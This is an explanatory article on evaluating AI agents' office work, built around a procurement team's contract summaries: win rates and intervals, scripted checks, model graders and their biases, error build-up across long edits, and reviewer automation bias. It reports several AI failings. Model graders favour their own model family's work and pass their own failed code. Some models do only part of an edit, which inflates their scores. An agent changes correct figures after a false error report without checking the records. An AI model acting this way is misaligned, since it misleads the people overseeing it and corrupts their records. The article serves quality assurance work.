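In a second, more direct experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long additional prompt, mostly about formatting, which required it to convert its files into images and look at them before submitting. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the prompt's general advice to check the work, but much of it is probably due to better-looking files. Clients care about the look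 of a report, so in many jobs this is a real improvement. In the contract summaries, however, better formatting would raise the agent's win rate without correcting any notice periods.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, deals with this problem by giving a zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, IBTimes UK reports. The procurement team can apply its own must-pass items to both versions after the graders have chosen.

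A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the work was dangerous or only needed a little more detail. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses in GDPval, they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses unfit for use, including the roughly 3% they rated catastrophic, meaning the work would do harm in real life, for example by giving a patient the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The experts looked only at losses, so the study can't show whether some winning deliverables also contained dangerous mistakes.

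### Reading the team's results

Suppose the graders record 16 wins for the agent, 8 ties and 16 losses. (These figures, like all of the team's, are illustrative.) Wins and ties together make 24 out of 40, or 60%, and a manager who hears "60%" may think that the agent has beaten the staff. But the staff's drafts also won 16 times and tied 8 times, so they have 60% too. The same results can produce three different headlines:

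| How the team counts ties | Agent's score |
| --- | --- |
| As successes | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| As half a success | 20 of 40 = 50% |
| As failures | 16 of 40 = 40% |

Counting ties as successes is reasonable for judging whether the agent can take over the work without a loss of quality, but misleading for judging whether it does the work better. OpenAI's announcements give only the combined figure for GDPval, but the benchmark's public leaderboard also lists wins separately, as Epoch AI notes. The simplest solution is for the team to report 16 wins, 8 ties and 16 losses.

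Forty pairs also leave a lot of room for chance. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for a percentage is the Wilson formula. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of pairs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 40, the interval is about 45% to 74%, so the agent's true rate of wins and ties could be anywhere from just under half to nearly three quarters. For outright wins, the interval is about 26% to 55%.

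The team would need about 370 pairs to narrow the interval to 5 percentage points either way. At three hours per human draft, that is 1,110 hours of writing, nearly twice the time needed to write a month's summaries by hand. The 40 drafts in the trial take 120 hours, and the buyers can use the better version from each pair once someone has checked it.

Asking three graders to judge each pair would produce 120 verdicts, but the team can't put *n* = 120 into the formula because there are still only 40 contracts. The extra graders help average out differences of opinion. The interval is also too narrow if half of the contracts use one supplier's standard text, because an agent that misreads that text in one contract will probably misread it in all 20.

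The team then checks the agent's 40 summaries against the five must-pass items.

| Verdict | Agent's summaries | Pass all five items | Fail at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Tie | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Loss | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 6 |

Thirteen of the 16 losing summaries have no serious error, and buyers could use them if they also earn enough graded points. However, three of the 24 summaries that won or tied do have a serious error and are unsafe. Two of those three were ties, and in both the employee had made the same mistake as the agent. The team should correct all six summaries with serious errors, look for a common cause, and review how its own staff read amendments.

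Like a small review sample, the trial will usually miss rare catastrophic failures. If the agent loses 40% of comparisons and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, as in GDPval, a month's 200 summaries would include two or three catastrophic ones on average. A random 40 of those summaries would have about a 62% chance of including none. The 3% comes from an older model and other kinds of work, so the team's real rate could be higher or lower.

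## Automated checks and model graders

In the comparison with human drafts, the team found serious errors in six of the agent's 40 summaries, but only because people checked them against the contracts. Doing that for all 200 summaries takes 100 hours a month, so the team will want to automate part of the work. A script that recalculates a date is almost never wrong, but it can settle only a narrow question. A model grader can score nearly anything, including the clarity of the prose, but it makes mistakes that are hard to notice. The team should run the most reliable checks first and use the model grader only for what those checks can't settle.

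### Scripts, source comparison and the rubric

A **deterministic test** is a program that always gives the same result for the same file. For a contract summary, a script can confirm that every required field contains an entry, that the notice deadline equals the renewal date minus the notice period, and that each quoted clause appears word for word in the contract. The quotation check should ignore differences in line breaks and quotation marks, or it will reject genuine quotations. Scanned contracts first need text recognition, which can introduce errors. If a test fails, something is nearly always wrong with the summary or the file, and the agent can try again before a reviewer reads the summary.

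The 90-day summary would pass all three tests. Another simple script would have caught the unopened amendment by comparing the files in the contract folder with those the agent opened, as recorded in the trace. If this script finds no unopened files, the summary could still be wrong, since an agent can open an amendment and ignore it.

The next check compares each entry with the source documents. For example, a second model that hasn't seen the summary extracts the notice period from every signed document, and a script compares the result with the summary. If the second model returns 180 days and the summary says 90, a person looks at the contract. The script's comparison is exact, but the extraction may be wrong. If both models miss the amendment, both will return 90 days and the script won't flag the error.

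Laban and colleagues used a related method in their document-corruption experiment. They wrote a parser, a program that breaks a text into its parts, for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, so a recipe loses no points for listing 200 g of butter as "0.2 kg" but loses many for a wrong quantity. Such parsers take time to write but are free to run.

The model grader runs last and applies the rubric. Item 8, for instance, requires the summary to explain legal terms that buyers do not use. A script can find the word "indemnity", but it can't check whether the explanation beside it would help a buyer.

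### Setting up a model grader

A model grader (researchers often call it an "LLM judge") gives single scores by reading one summary at a time, along with the brief, the signed documents and the rubric. Its prompt includes an instruction to quote the relevant passage for each rubric item and then answer "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell" in a fixed format that a program can record. A script can check that the quotation is real, and a person handles the items marked "cannot tell".

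For pairs, the grader compares two versions as the human graders did, but the program runs each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) records a tie when the two runs pick different winners, and keeps the winner when one run picks a winner and the other is a tie. Pairs are useful for choosing between two agents, but a winning summary can still contain a serious error, as one did in the team's trial.

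The choice of documents to give the grader matters too. A team might include the relevant line from a register of amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when such a register has gaps. The researchers took 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced and had four models check answers that cited the old ones. With a correct register, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so that 24 outdated standards appeared to be in force. The models still had the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents.

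| Model | Caught using the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete register added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, although Claude's gain could be due to chance. It also brought back false alarms about older standards that were still in force. The experiment covered only documents replaced in full, so the numbers may not carry over to contract amendments, which often change a single clause. Still, it seems safer to have a script look up the register and give the grader only the signed documents.

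Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the model gave the right reason, and the team should do the same. If a grader fails the 90-day summary for clumsy wording, its verdict is right, but it has missed the error in the notice period.

### Validating the grader against experts

To validate a grader, experts grade a set of summaries without seeing the grader's results, and the team then runs the grader on the same set. The team needs to know what share of the good summaries the grader passes and what share of the bad ones it passes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95 of 100 summaries are good, a grader that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the bad ones. The set therefore needs plenty of bad summaries, including some that look fine. It should leave out any summaries the team used to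 adjust the grader's prompt, since the grader will probably do better on those than on new ones.

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5 and trained to choose between deliverables as experts in the occupation would. Its agreement score with human experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between one expert and another. Random picks would score 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin.

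The grader's agreement with the experts was lower for outputs from capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured work that resembled its own. Both agreement scores were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell apart from a professional's. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, some because the grader had no internet access and others because it could run only Python code. The published figures don't show how often the grader preferred a bad deliverable or how often it rejected a good one, so a team can't use them to estimate how many errors the grader would miss.

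In an appendix, Laban and colleagues compared several general-purpose measures with their parsers' scores on 9,851 edited documents. One measure was a GPT 5.4 grader that rated from 0 to 100 how well each document kept its original meaning. According to the paper's main text, these measures captured at most 25% of the variance in the parsers' scores, but this is true only of the harder half of the sample, where the edited document was about as long as the original. GPT 5.4 did best on that half, with a correlation of 0.474 (about 22% of the variance). On the full sample, its correlation was 0.634 (about 40%).

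GPT 5.4 tended to give high scores to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. Overrating such documents is the kind of mistake the procurement team most needs to avoid. But GPT 5.4 gave each document one overall score, and a grader that checks one rubric item at a time might do better.

### Bias towards length, position, style and family

Formatting can strongly affect which answer a model grader prefers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown with elements such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth model, GPT-4o, was close to the humans. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.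 The shared template from the comparison with human drafts also largely avoids this problem.

The evidence on whether model graders favour longer answers is mixed. In the same study, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found only a mild effect, with the longer answer winning 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a much stronger effect on two sets of pairs written to mislead graders. Adjusting the verdicts for length and format raised agreement with the correct answers from 0.58 to 0.86 on one set and from 0.63 to 0.80 on the other. The researchers used the correct answers to fit this adjustment, so a team would need expert-graded items to do the same.

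Soumik found almost no position bias, but the test used two identical answers, which a grader can easily call a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare different summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one pair. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the numbers were 68 and 38. Since models differ this much, the team has to test its own grader.

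Swapping the order turns these contradictory verdicts into ties, but it doesn't correct a preference for long answers. Order also affects single scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that results depend on the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria. It recommends repeating the grading with the lists in different orders and combining the results.

A grader may also favour its own work or that of its **model family**, the related models from one developer. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models for this bias, using requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas". On a programming test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed requirement in its own code as in code from unrelated models. It was still the most accurate grader on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On the simple writing instructions, most models'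 bias was small enough to be due to chance. On medical conversations, some models graded their own answers more harshly than others'.

Models' bias toward their own answers was worse in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading, but a rubric alone may not remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models without a rubric ranked their own medical answers 1.26 places higher than other models did, and the gap was still 1.22 places with a rubric. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a different developer than the agent's model.

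Soumik combined three remedies: a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers. Together they raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the highest agreement reached was 71%.

Graders also differ in how strict they are. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning about German law, the pass rate at a fixed threshold of 50 points depended on which model did the grading, though the ranking of the tested systems was stable. Adjusting each grader's scores by its average difference from blind human grades mostly removed the effect on pass rates.

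### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the team's grader passes 160 of the month's 200 summaries, or 80%. Experts have also graded a separate set of 100 summaries, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. The grader passes 57 of the good ones (95%) and 16 of the bad ones (40%). All of these figures are illustrative. If *g* is the true share of good summaries in the month's work, then

0.80 = 0.95*g* + 0.40(1 − *g*),

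which gives

*g* = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73.

So only about 73% of the summaries are good, although the grader passed 80%. The formula goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. For the 200 summaries, it implies roughly these numbers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
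| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good summaries | 138 | 7 | 145 |
| Bad summaries | 22 | 33 | 55 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

About 14% of the summaries the grader passed (22 of 160) are bad, and the formula can't show which ones. The grader can still help the team decide what to read first. A reviewer who spends 20 hours on the 40 failed summaries will find about 33 bad ones, compared with about 11 in 40 summaries chosen at random.

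The estimate of 73% is rough because it depends on only 100 expert grades. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 88%. Even if the grader scored an unlimited number of summaries, the interval would narrow only to about 63% to 85%, because the team would still be estimating the grader's error rates from the same 100 expert grades.

The team could instead have experts grade 100 randomly chosen summaries from the agent. If 73 were good, the interval would be about 64% to 81%, so the estimate would be better without the grader. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a grader to improve the estimate. Their results imply that a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right at least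 85% of the time to have any chance of improving the estimate.

The expert-graded set doesn't need the same share of bad summaries as the month's work, so the team can add summaries that reviewers rejected in the past. But the errors in the set have to be similar to those in the month's work. Suppose most of the bad summaries in the set omit the liability cap, while this month's miss amendments, and the grader passes 60% of summaries with that second error. Then the true share of good summaries is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 57%.

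According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the team can keep using the same set after switching agents, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if the new agent's model is from the same family as the grader's, because the grader could then pass more of the new agent's bad summaries. Experts should therefore grade some of the new agent's summaries before the team relies on the old error rates.

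## Placing checks inside long assignments

An agent can write a contract summary in one short run. If a script or a reviewer rejects it, the agent can write another in 5 minutes without changing anything else. In a longer assignment, each step starts from the file the previous step produced, so an early mistake can spread to every later step.

Suppose the procurement team asks the agent to turn its 200 approved summaries into a purchasing plan for next year. The agent combines them into one table, splits the table by department, converts foreign currencies, sorts the contracts by notice deadline, adds up the spending for each quarter and writes a memo on which contracts to cancel. With smaller edits in between, the work takes 20 steps. At step 4, while splitting the table, the agent puts one department's deadlines next to the wrong suppliers. It carries out the remaining 16 steps correctly.

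The final reviewer gets a memo whose dates match the table and whose totals add up, because the agent derived them all from the same damaged table. To find the mistake, she has to go back to the summaries. Even if she finds it, the agent has to redo everything from step 4 on, and she has to review the result again.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a mathematical model of text generation in which an early deviation raises the chance of error at every later position. In this model, an inspection that finds the deviation and restores a correct state ends the effect. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested something similar on 31 maths problems by corrupting the result of a single tool call. Accuracy fell most when the agent did no verification, and a mandatory reflection step recovered much of the loss.

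### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

The most detailed evidence on long assignments comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026. To grade edited documents, researchers normally need an expert to prepare a correct version for every edit. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with a second one that undoes it.

One of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model is told to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it is told to merge the files in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The score is sim(*s*, *ŝ*), where *s* is the original and *ŝ* is the restored version. It runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the parsers described earlier.

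The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents to edit are real files of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and each set has 5 to 10 pairs of edits. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need, like those it might find in a shared office folder. Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten pairs in a row, or 20 interactions, with each pair starting from the documents the previous pair produced.

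The method can't show which edit in a pair caused the damage, and it excludes work with no exact reverse, such as improving the style of a report. A model can also score well by doing only part of the first edit, because a smaller change is easier to undo. A GPT 5.4 grader classified 16.7% of a sample of edits as partial, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' performance.

### Results after 20 interactions

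Every model damaged the documents, and the average score across all 19 fell to about 50%. These are the results for the best three:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden drop of 10 points or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

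The last column matters a lot for quality assurance. In individual runs, a document often came through several pairs almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. The averages don't show this pattern because they decline smoothly, which suggests that each edit does a little harm. Drops of at least 10 points made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of the loss for each of the other two. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* describes the top models as corrupting data "about one-quarter of the time", but the 25% is the average loss per document after 20 interactions. Most individual edits did far less damage than that, though a few did far more.

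The kind of damage also depended on the model. Deletions caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most of the Claude models' loss came from content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' 98% threshold for being ready for delegated work in only 11 of the 52 fields.

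Short trials poorly predicted performance on long assignments. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. In a separate run on fewer documents, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, but only 67% when the edits varied. The purchasing plan is closer to the harder, varied case because nearly every step is different.

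Laban and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time:

- **Document length.** After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% of those of about 10,000.
- **Irrelevant files.** Removing them raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. After two interactions the difference was only 0.4 points.
- **More interactions.** Damage slowed after the first 20 interactions but never stopped. By interaction 100, GPT 5.4 was below 60%.
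- **Tools.** A basic harness that let models read files, write files and run code lowered the final scores of four GPT models by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's by 3.

The first two results suggest that splitting the register into smaller tables and keeping unrelated contracts out of the agent's folder would help. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) also points to size as the problem, in a deployed agent running the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

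Tools didn't help. A program can copy 200 rows without an error, but the models often didn't use one. GPT 4.1 mostly wrote out the new file itself, and even GPT 5.4 made fewer than half of its edits by running code. Using the tools also meant reading two to five times as much text, which tends to make models less accurate.

### Newer models and better harnesses

Microsoft's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that its simple harness does not represent production systems. Such systems can limit the damage with verification loops and tools built for a particular field. The scores also don't measure whether the model completed the user's task or satisfied the user.

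These are fair qualifications, but the note gives no figures for how much verification helps. And if a procurement team gives a general-purpose agent a folder and some file tools, its setup may be closer to the simple harness than to a specialized system.

The published scores stop at models from March 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that, so current models probably do better. But the basic difficulty remains. *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of 210 editing tasks on files in their native formats, found that performance fell substantially across the tested combinations of model and harness when agents had to keep track of changes over more steps.

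A harness seems to help when the model doesn't have to retype text that should stay the same. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared two ways of matching classical texts with their translations. When a model returned the passages directly, 437 of 452 outputs were valid. When an agent used a program to copy them, every output was valid. A validator also checked the agent's work but never found an error, so the improvement came from the copying. On long documents, the agent had defects in 0.70% of text units, versus 1.44% for the direct method. On short, prepared passages, the agent's advantage in finding the right matches was small and may have been due to chance.

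The prompts in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) restrict the model to three kinds of operation: replacing a passage, inserting text after it, or deleting it. Each operation must quote a passage that occurs exactly once in the document. A program then makes the change and copies the rest of the document exactly. The researchers designed this method for updating an agent's instructions, but a team could also use it to change one clause in a contract.

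Small edits can also produce better work. On one set of competitive programming problems in *Solvita* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 82.4 when it repaired its solutions in small patches and 75.8 when it rewrote them in full. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount. The gain could be smaller for a purchasing plan because, unlike a program, it doesn't come with tests that show whether a patch worked. *PatchWrite* (2026), which edits research manuscripts line by line, accepts a change only if the file still compiles into a PDF. This check catches edits that break the file, but not content errors such as wrong deadlines in a table.

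### Comparing versions

To catch those deadlines, the team needs something reliable to compare the new table with. It should keep the 200 approved summaries in a folder that the agent can read but not change, and have the harness save a numbered copy of the work after every step. In IT Brew, Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, similarly recommends saving each stage's output as a plain text file and checking the word count of any document that isn't supposed to change.

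The most important time to compare versions is after a **structural edit**, one that splits, merges, reorders or reclassifies the contents. Laban and colleagues found that models had much more trouble with these than with local changes to a piece of text. In the purchasing plan, step 4 is a structural edit, and a script could make three comparisons after it:

| Check | A contract is missing | A contract's value has changed | Two deadlines have swapped places |
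| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There are still 200 contracts | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The total annual value is the same | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Every field matches the previous version, contract by contract | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Counts and totals take minutes to set up and are worth having, but they are best at finding deletions, and the strongest models more often alter content than delete it. The third check is therefore the one that would have caught the misplaced deadlines. It requires a contract number on every row so the script can match the rows after the agent reorders them.

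The team also has to specify what each step may change. Splitting the table should change no values, and converting currencies should change only the amounts, which a script can recalculate. If the new layout makes a direct comparison difficult, the team can use the idea behind DELEGATE-52 and reverse the step. For example, a script can stack the department tables, sort the rows by contract number and compare the result with the table from step 3. A script is better for this than the agent, which might introduce a new error while reversing the step.

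Newer models can use exact feedback of this kind well. In *GoldiBench* (2026), a test of professional editing, GPT-6.1 Sol received the starting version and the target, and after each round it got a measure of how far its work was from the target. It passed 45% to 88% of the tasks, depending on the application, while a random search with the same tools passed 3% to 6%. People in an office seldom have a finished target, but they know which parts of a file should stay the same.

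### Restarting from the last verified version

When the comparison fails at step 4, the simplest repair is to discard that step's output and anything the agent has since built on it, then start again from version 3. Correcting only the deadlines in the finished memo could leave the quarterly totals wrong. *Deep Interaction* (2026), a method for correcting a model's reasoning, similarly removes all the text after a passage the user corrects, except section headings, because errors in intermediate steps often carry forward.

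The agent's old notes should go too. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested small models that took over an earlier agent's work along with an outdated conclusion. Without an up-to-date note to compare it with, all of them tended to follow the outdated conclusion, and their accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The stronger ones did well when they had both notes. Larger models may be less easily misled, but it takes little effort to open a new session containing only the brief, version 3 and a description of what went wrong.

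That description has to be accurate. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that received false reports of errors in correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the false report and made a damaging change in about 35% of runs. In one case, a message wrongly claimed that the approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88, and the agent had the correct figure changed without checking the records. So if the comparison script flags a difference, the team should confirm that it is a real error before asking the agent to fix it. If the agent has already changed something that was right, the team can use the saved version to undo the change.

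### How often to check

Assume that each of the 20 steps has a 3% chance of causing serious damage, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%.

The 3% is an illustration, but the result is close to the share of DELEGATE-52 runs that had a sudden drop, which was 38% to 55% for the top three models.

Now suppose that checks catch and repair 80% of the damage. Each step then has a 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6% chance of causing damage that stays in the file, and over the whole assignment that chance is

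1 − 0.994^20 ≈ 11%.

So about one purchasing plan in nine would still contain serious damage that nobody had noticed. Running the same check again wouldn't help much, because a script that doesn't compare the deadlines will miss the swapped ones every time.

A single check at the end would also give 11% if it could catch 80% of the damage from all 20 steps, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of checks. The number of checks mainly affects how much work the agent has to repeat. In the table below, the agent restarts from the last verified version whenever a check finds damage. The figures count only the first repair and assume that it works.

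| When the team checks | Number of checks | Average number of steps redone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After step 20 only | 1 | 7.7 |
| After every 5 steps | 4 | 2.3 |
| After every step | 20 | 0.5 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few checks. Going from one check to four saves more than five steps on average, while going from four to 20 saves fewer than two. A script can easily run 20 checks, but a person who spent 10 minutes on each would need more than three hours.

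A single final check will probably also catch less damage than the calculation assumes. By step 20, the agent has sorted, converted and summarized the data, so a reviewer has little left to compare directly with the summaries. If the final review catches only 50% of the damage, about 26% of plans will contain undetected damage. Saved versions and early comparisons can therefore improve detection as well as reduce rework, if they show the reviewer something she couldn't have seen at the end.

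### Where to stop for a person

People seem to have limited patience for supervising an agent while it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. Eight wanted to do something else while it ran and review the work afterward. But nine found the agent's records, including its plans and screenshots, too long or repetitive. One said that if he missed the right moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back."

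*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger but less controlled study, gives a similar impression. It analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using the agent OpenClaw. Users' priorities were mostly met when they described what the agent delivered, but mostly unmet when they described supervising it. People who post on Reddit aren't typical office workers, and a language model labelled the posts. Neither study tested how many interruptions people will accept, so a team has to find that out for itself.

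The procurement team could have scripts check every step and pause the agent three times for a person to review its work. The first pause comes after the agent has combined the summaries into a table, since every later step depends on it. A buyer compares a few rows, including some with amendments, with the summaries. The second comes after the last structural edit, before the agent writes the memo. The reviewer sees a list of the changes that the scripts couldn't explain, which is much shorter than the full trace.

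The third stop is the finished memo. Some faults appear only here because they concern the plan as a whole. For instance, each cancellation may look sensible alone, but together they could leave a department without a supplier. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* makes the same point more generally, arguing that you can't judge a quality that depends on the complete document by inspecting the work so far.

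The team can have a model prepare this last review. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives a verifier its own workspace and tools for looking up evidence. The verifier investigates claims on which several runs of the same assignment disagree, and also challenges claims on which they all agree. This method chose among finished outputs better than every method it was compared with. For the purchasing plan, the team could run the assignment three times and have the verifier show the buyer where the recommended cancellations differ. The buyer should still approve the list before any notices go out, because a supplier may refuse to reinstate a contract cancelled by mistake.

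## Why reviewers accept flawed work, and what helps

The purchasing plan ends with a buyer approving the cancellations, and each monthly summary ends with a reviewer approving a page. These approvals protect the team only if the approver would notice a serious error. Often they wouldn't, because of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and in monitoring jobs follow a system's wrong advice and overlook problems that the system doesn't flag. Similarly, a reviewer may accept the 90-day notice period because it is on the page, or never look for amendments because the page mentions none. The report adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable, and a team has some control over all of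 these.

### How repeated success reduces checking

Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it. One had checked carefully at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others blamed time pressure, and some noticed the lapse only when something went wrong.

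If a reviewer found the last 40 summaries fine, she can reasonably assume the next one probably is too. But by the formula used earlier for samples, the serious error rate could still be as high as about 7%, and that limit holds only if she really checked all 40. If she skimmed the last 25, she learned almost nothing from them, yet she will probably remember them as 25 more successes.

Field data show a similar shift. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 or more used it over 40% of the time. This suggests growing trust, but The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, cautions that some users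 may just be changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time versus 5% for new users. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, they step in when something seems unusual. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose failures are visible, but it can miss a defect in a summary that looks normal.

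People who approve each of an agent's actions may not be reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. Since most commands are harmless, a careful person would also approve most of them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session was to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

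Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Reviewing a contract for 30 minutes is also very different from clicking through prompts. Still, a reviewer who has to get through 200 pages in the same template may end up working in much the same way as the testers.

### When less checking is sensible

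Accepting AI output unread isn't always over-reliance. One professional interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues wouldn't use it directly in high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. If an agent drafts the agenda for a weekly meeting and leaves out an item, somebody will mention it at the meeting. Checking the agenda against last month's emails would take more time than adding the missing item then.

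Over-reliance begins when people skip a check that the stakes called for. If reviewers decide which contracts to check, they make that decision while busy, when a high-stakes contract can easily look routine. That is another reason for the team to identify its high-stakes contracts in advance, but it should avoid marking too much as urgent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on automation before testing AI security auditors, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. If the comparison script flags 50 harmless differences a day, reviewers will probably start ignoring it.

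### Checks that could not have found the defect

In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, each of the 36 participants received correct code in two short tasks, code with a silent defect in two and code that failed visibly in two. Their work had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in, but participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

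Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They readily identified the visible failures, as expected given that they couldn't hand in the code until the check passed. After missing a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when participants had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning of a missed defect.

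Most of them did make an effort. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without following this sequence.)

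In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, while rerunning the supplied example might not. Across all the tasks, participants in five attempts had a result in front of them that revealed an error but didn't realize what it meant.

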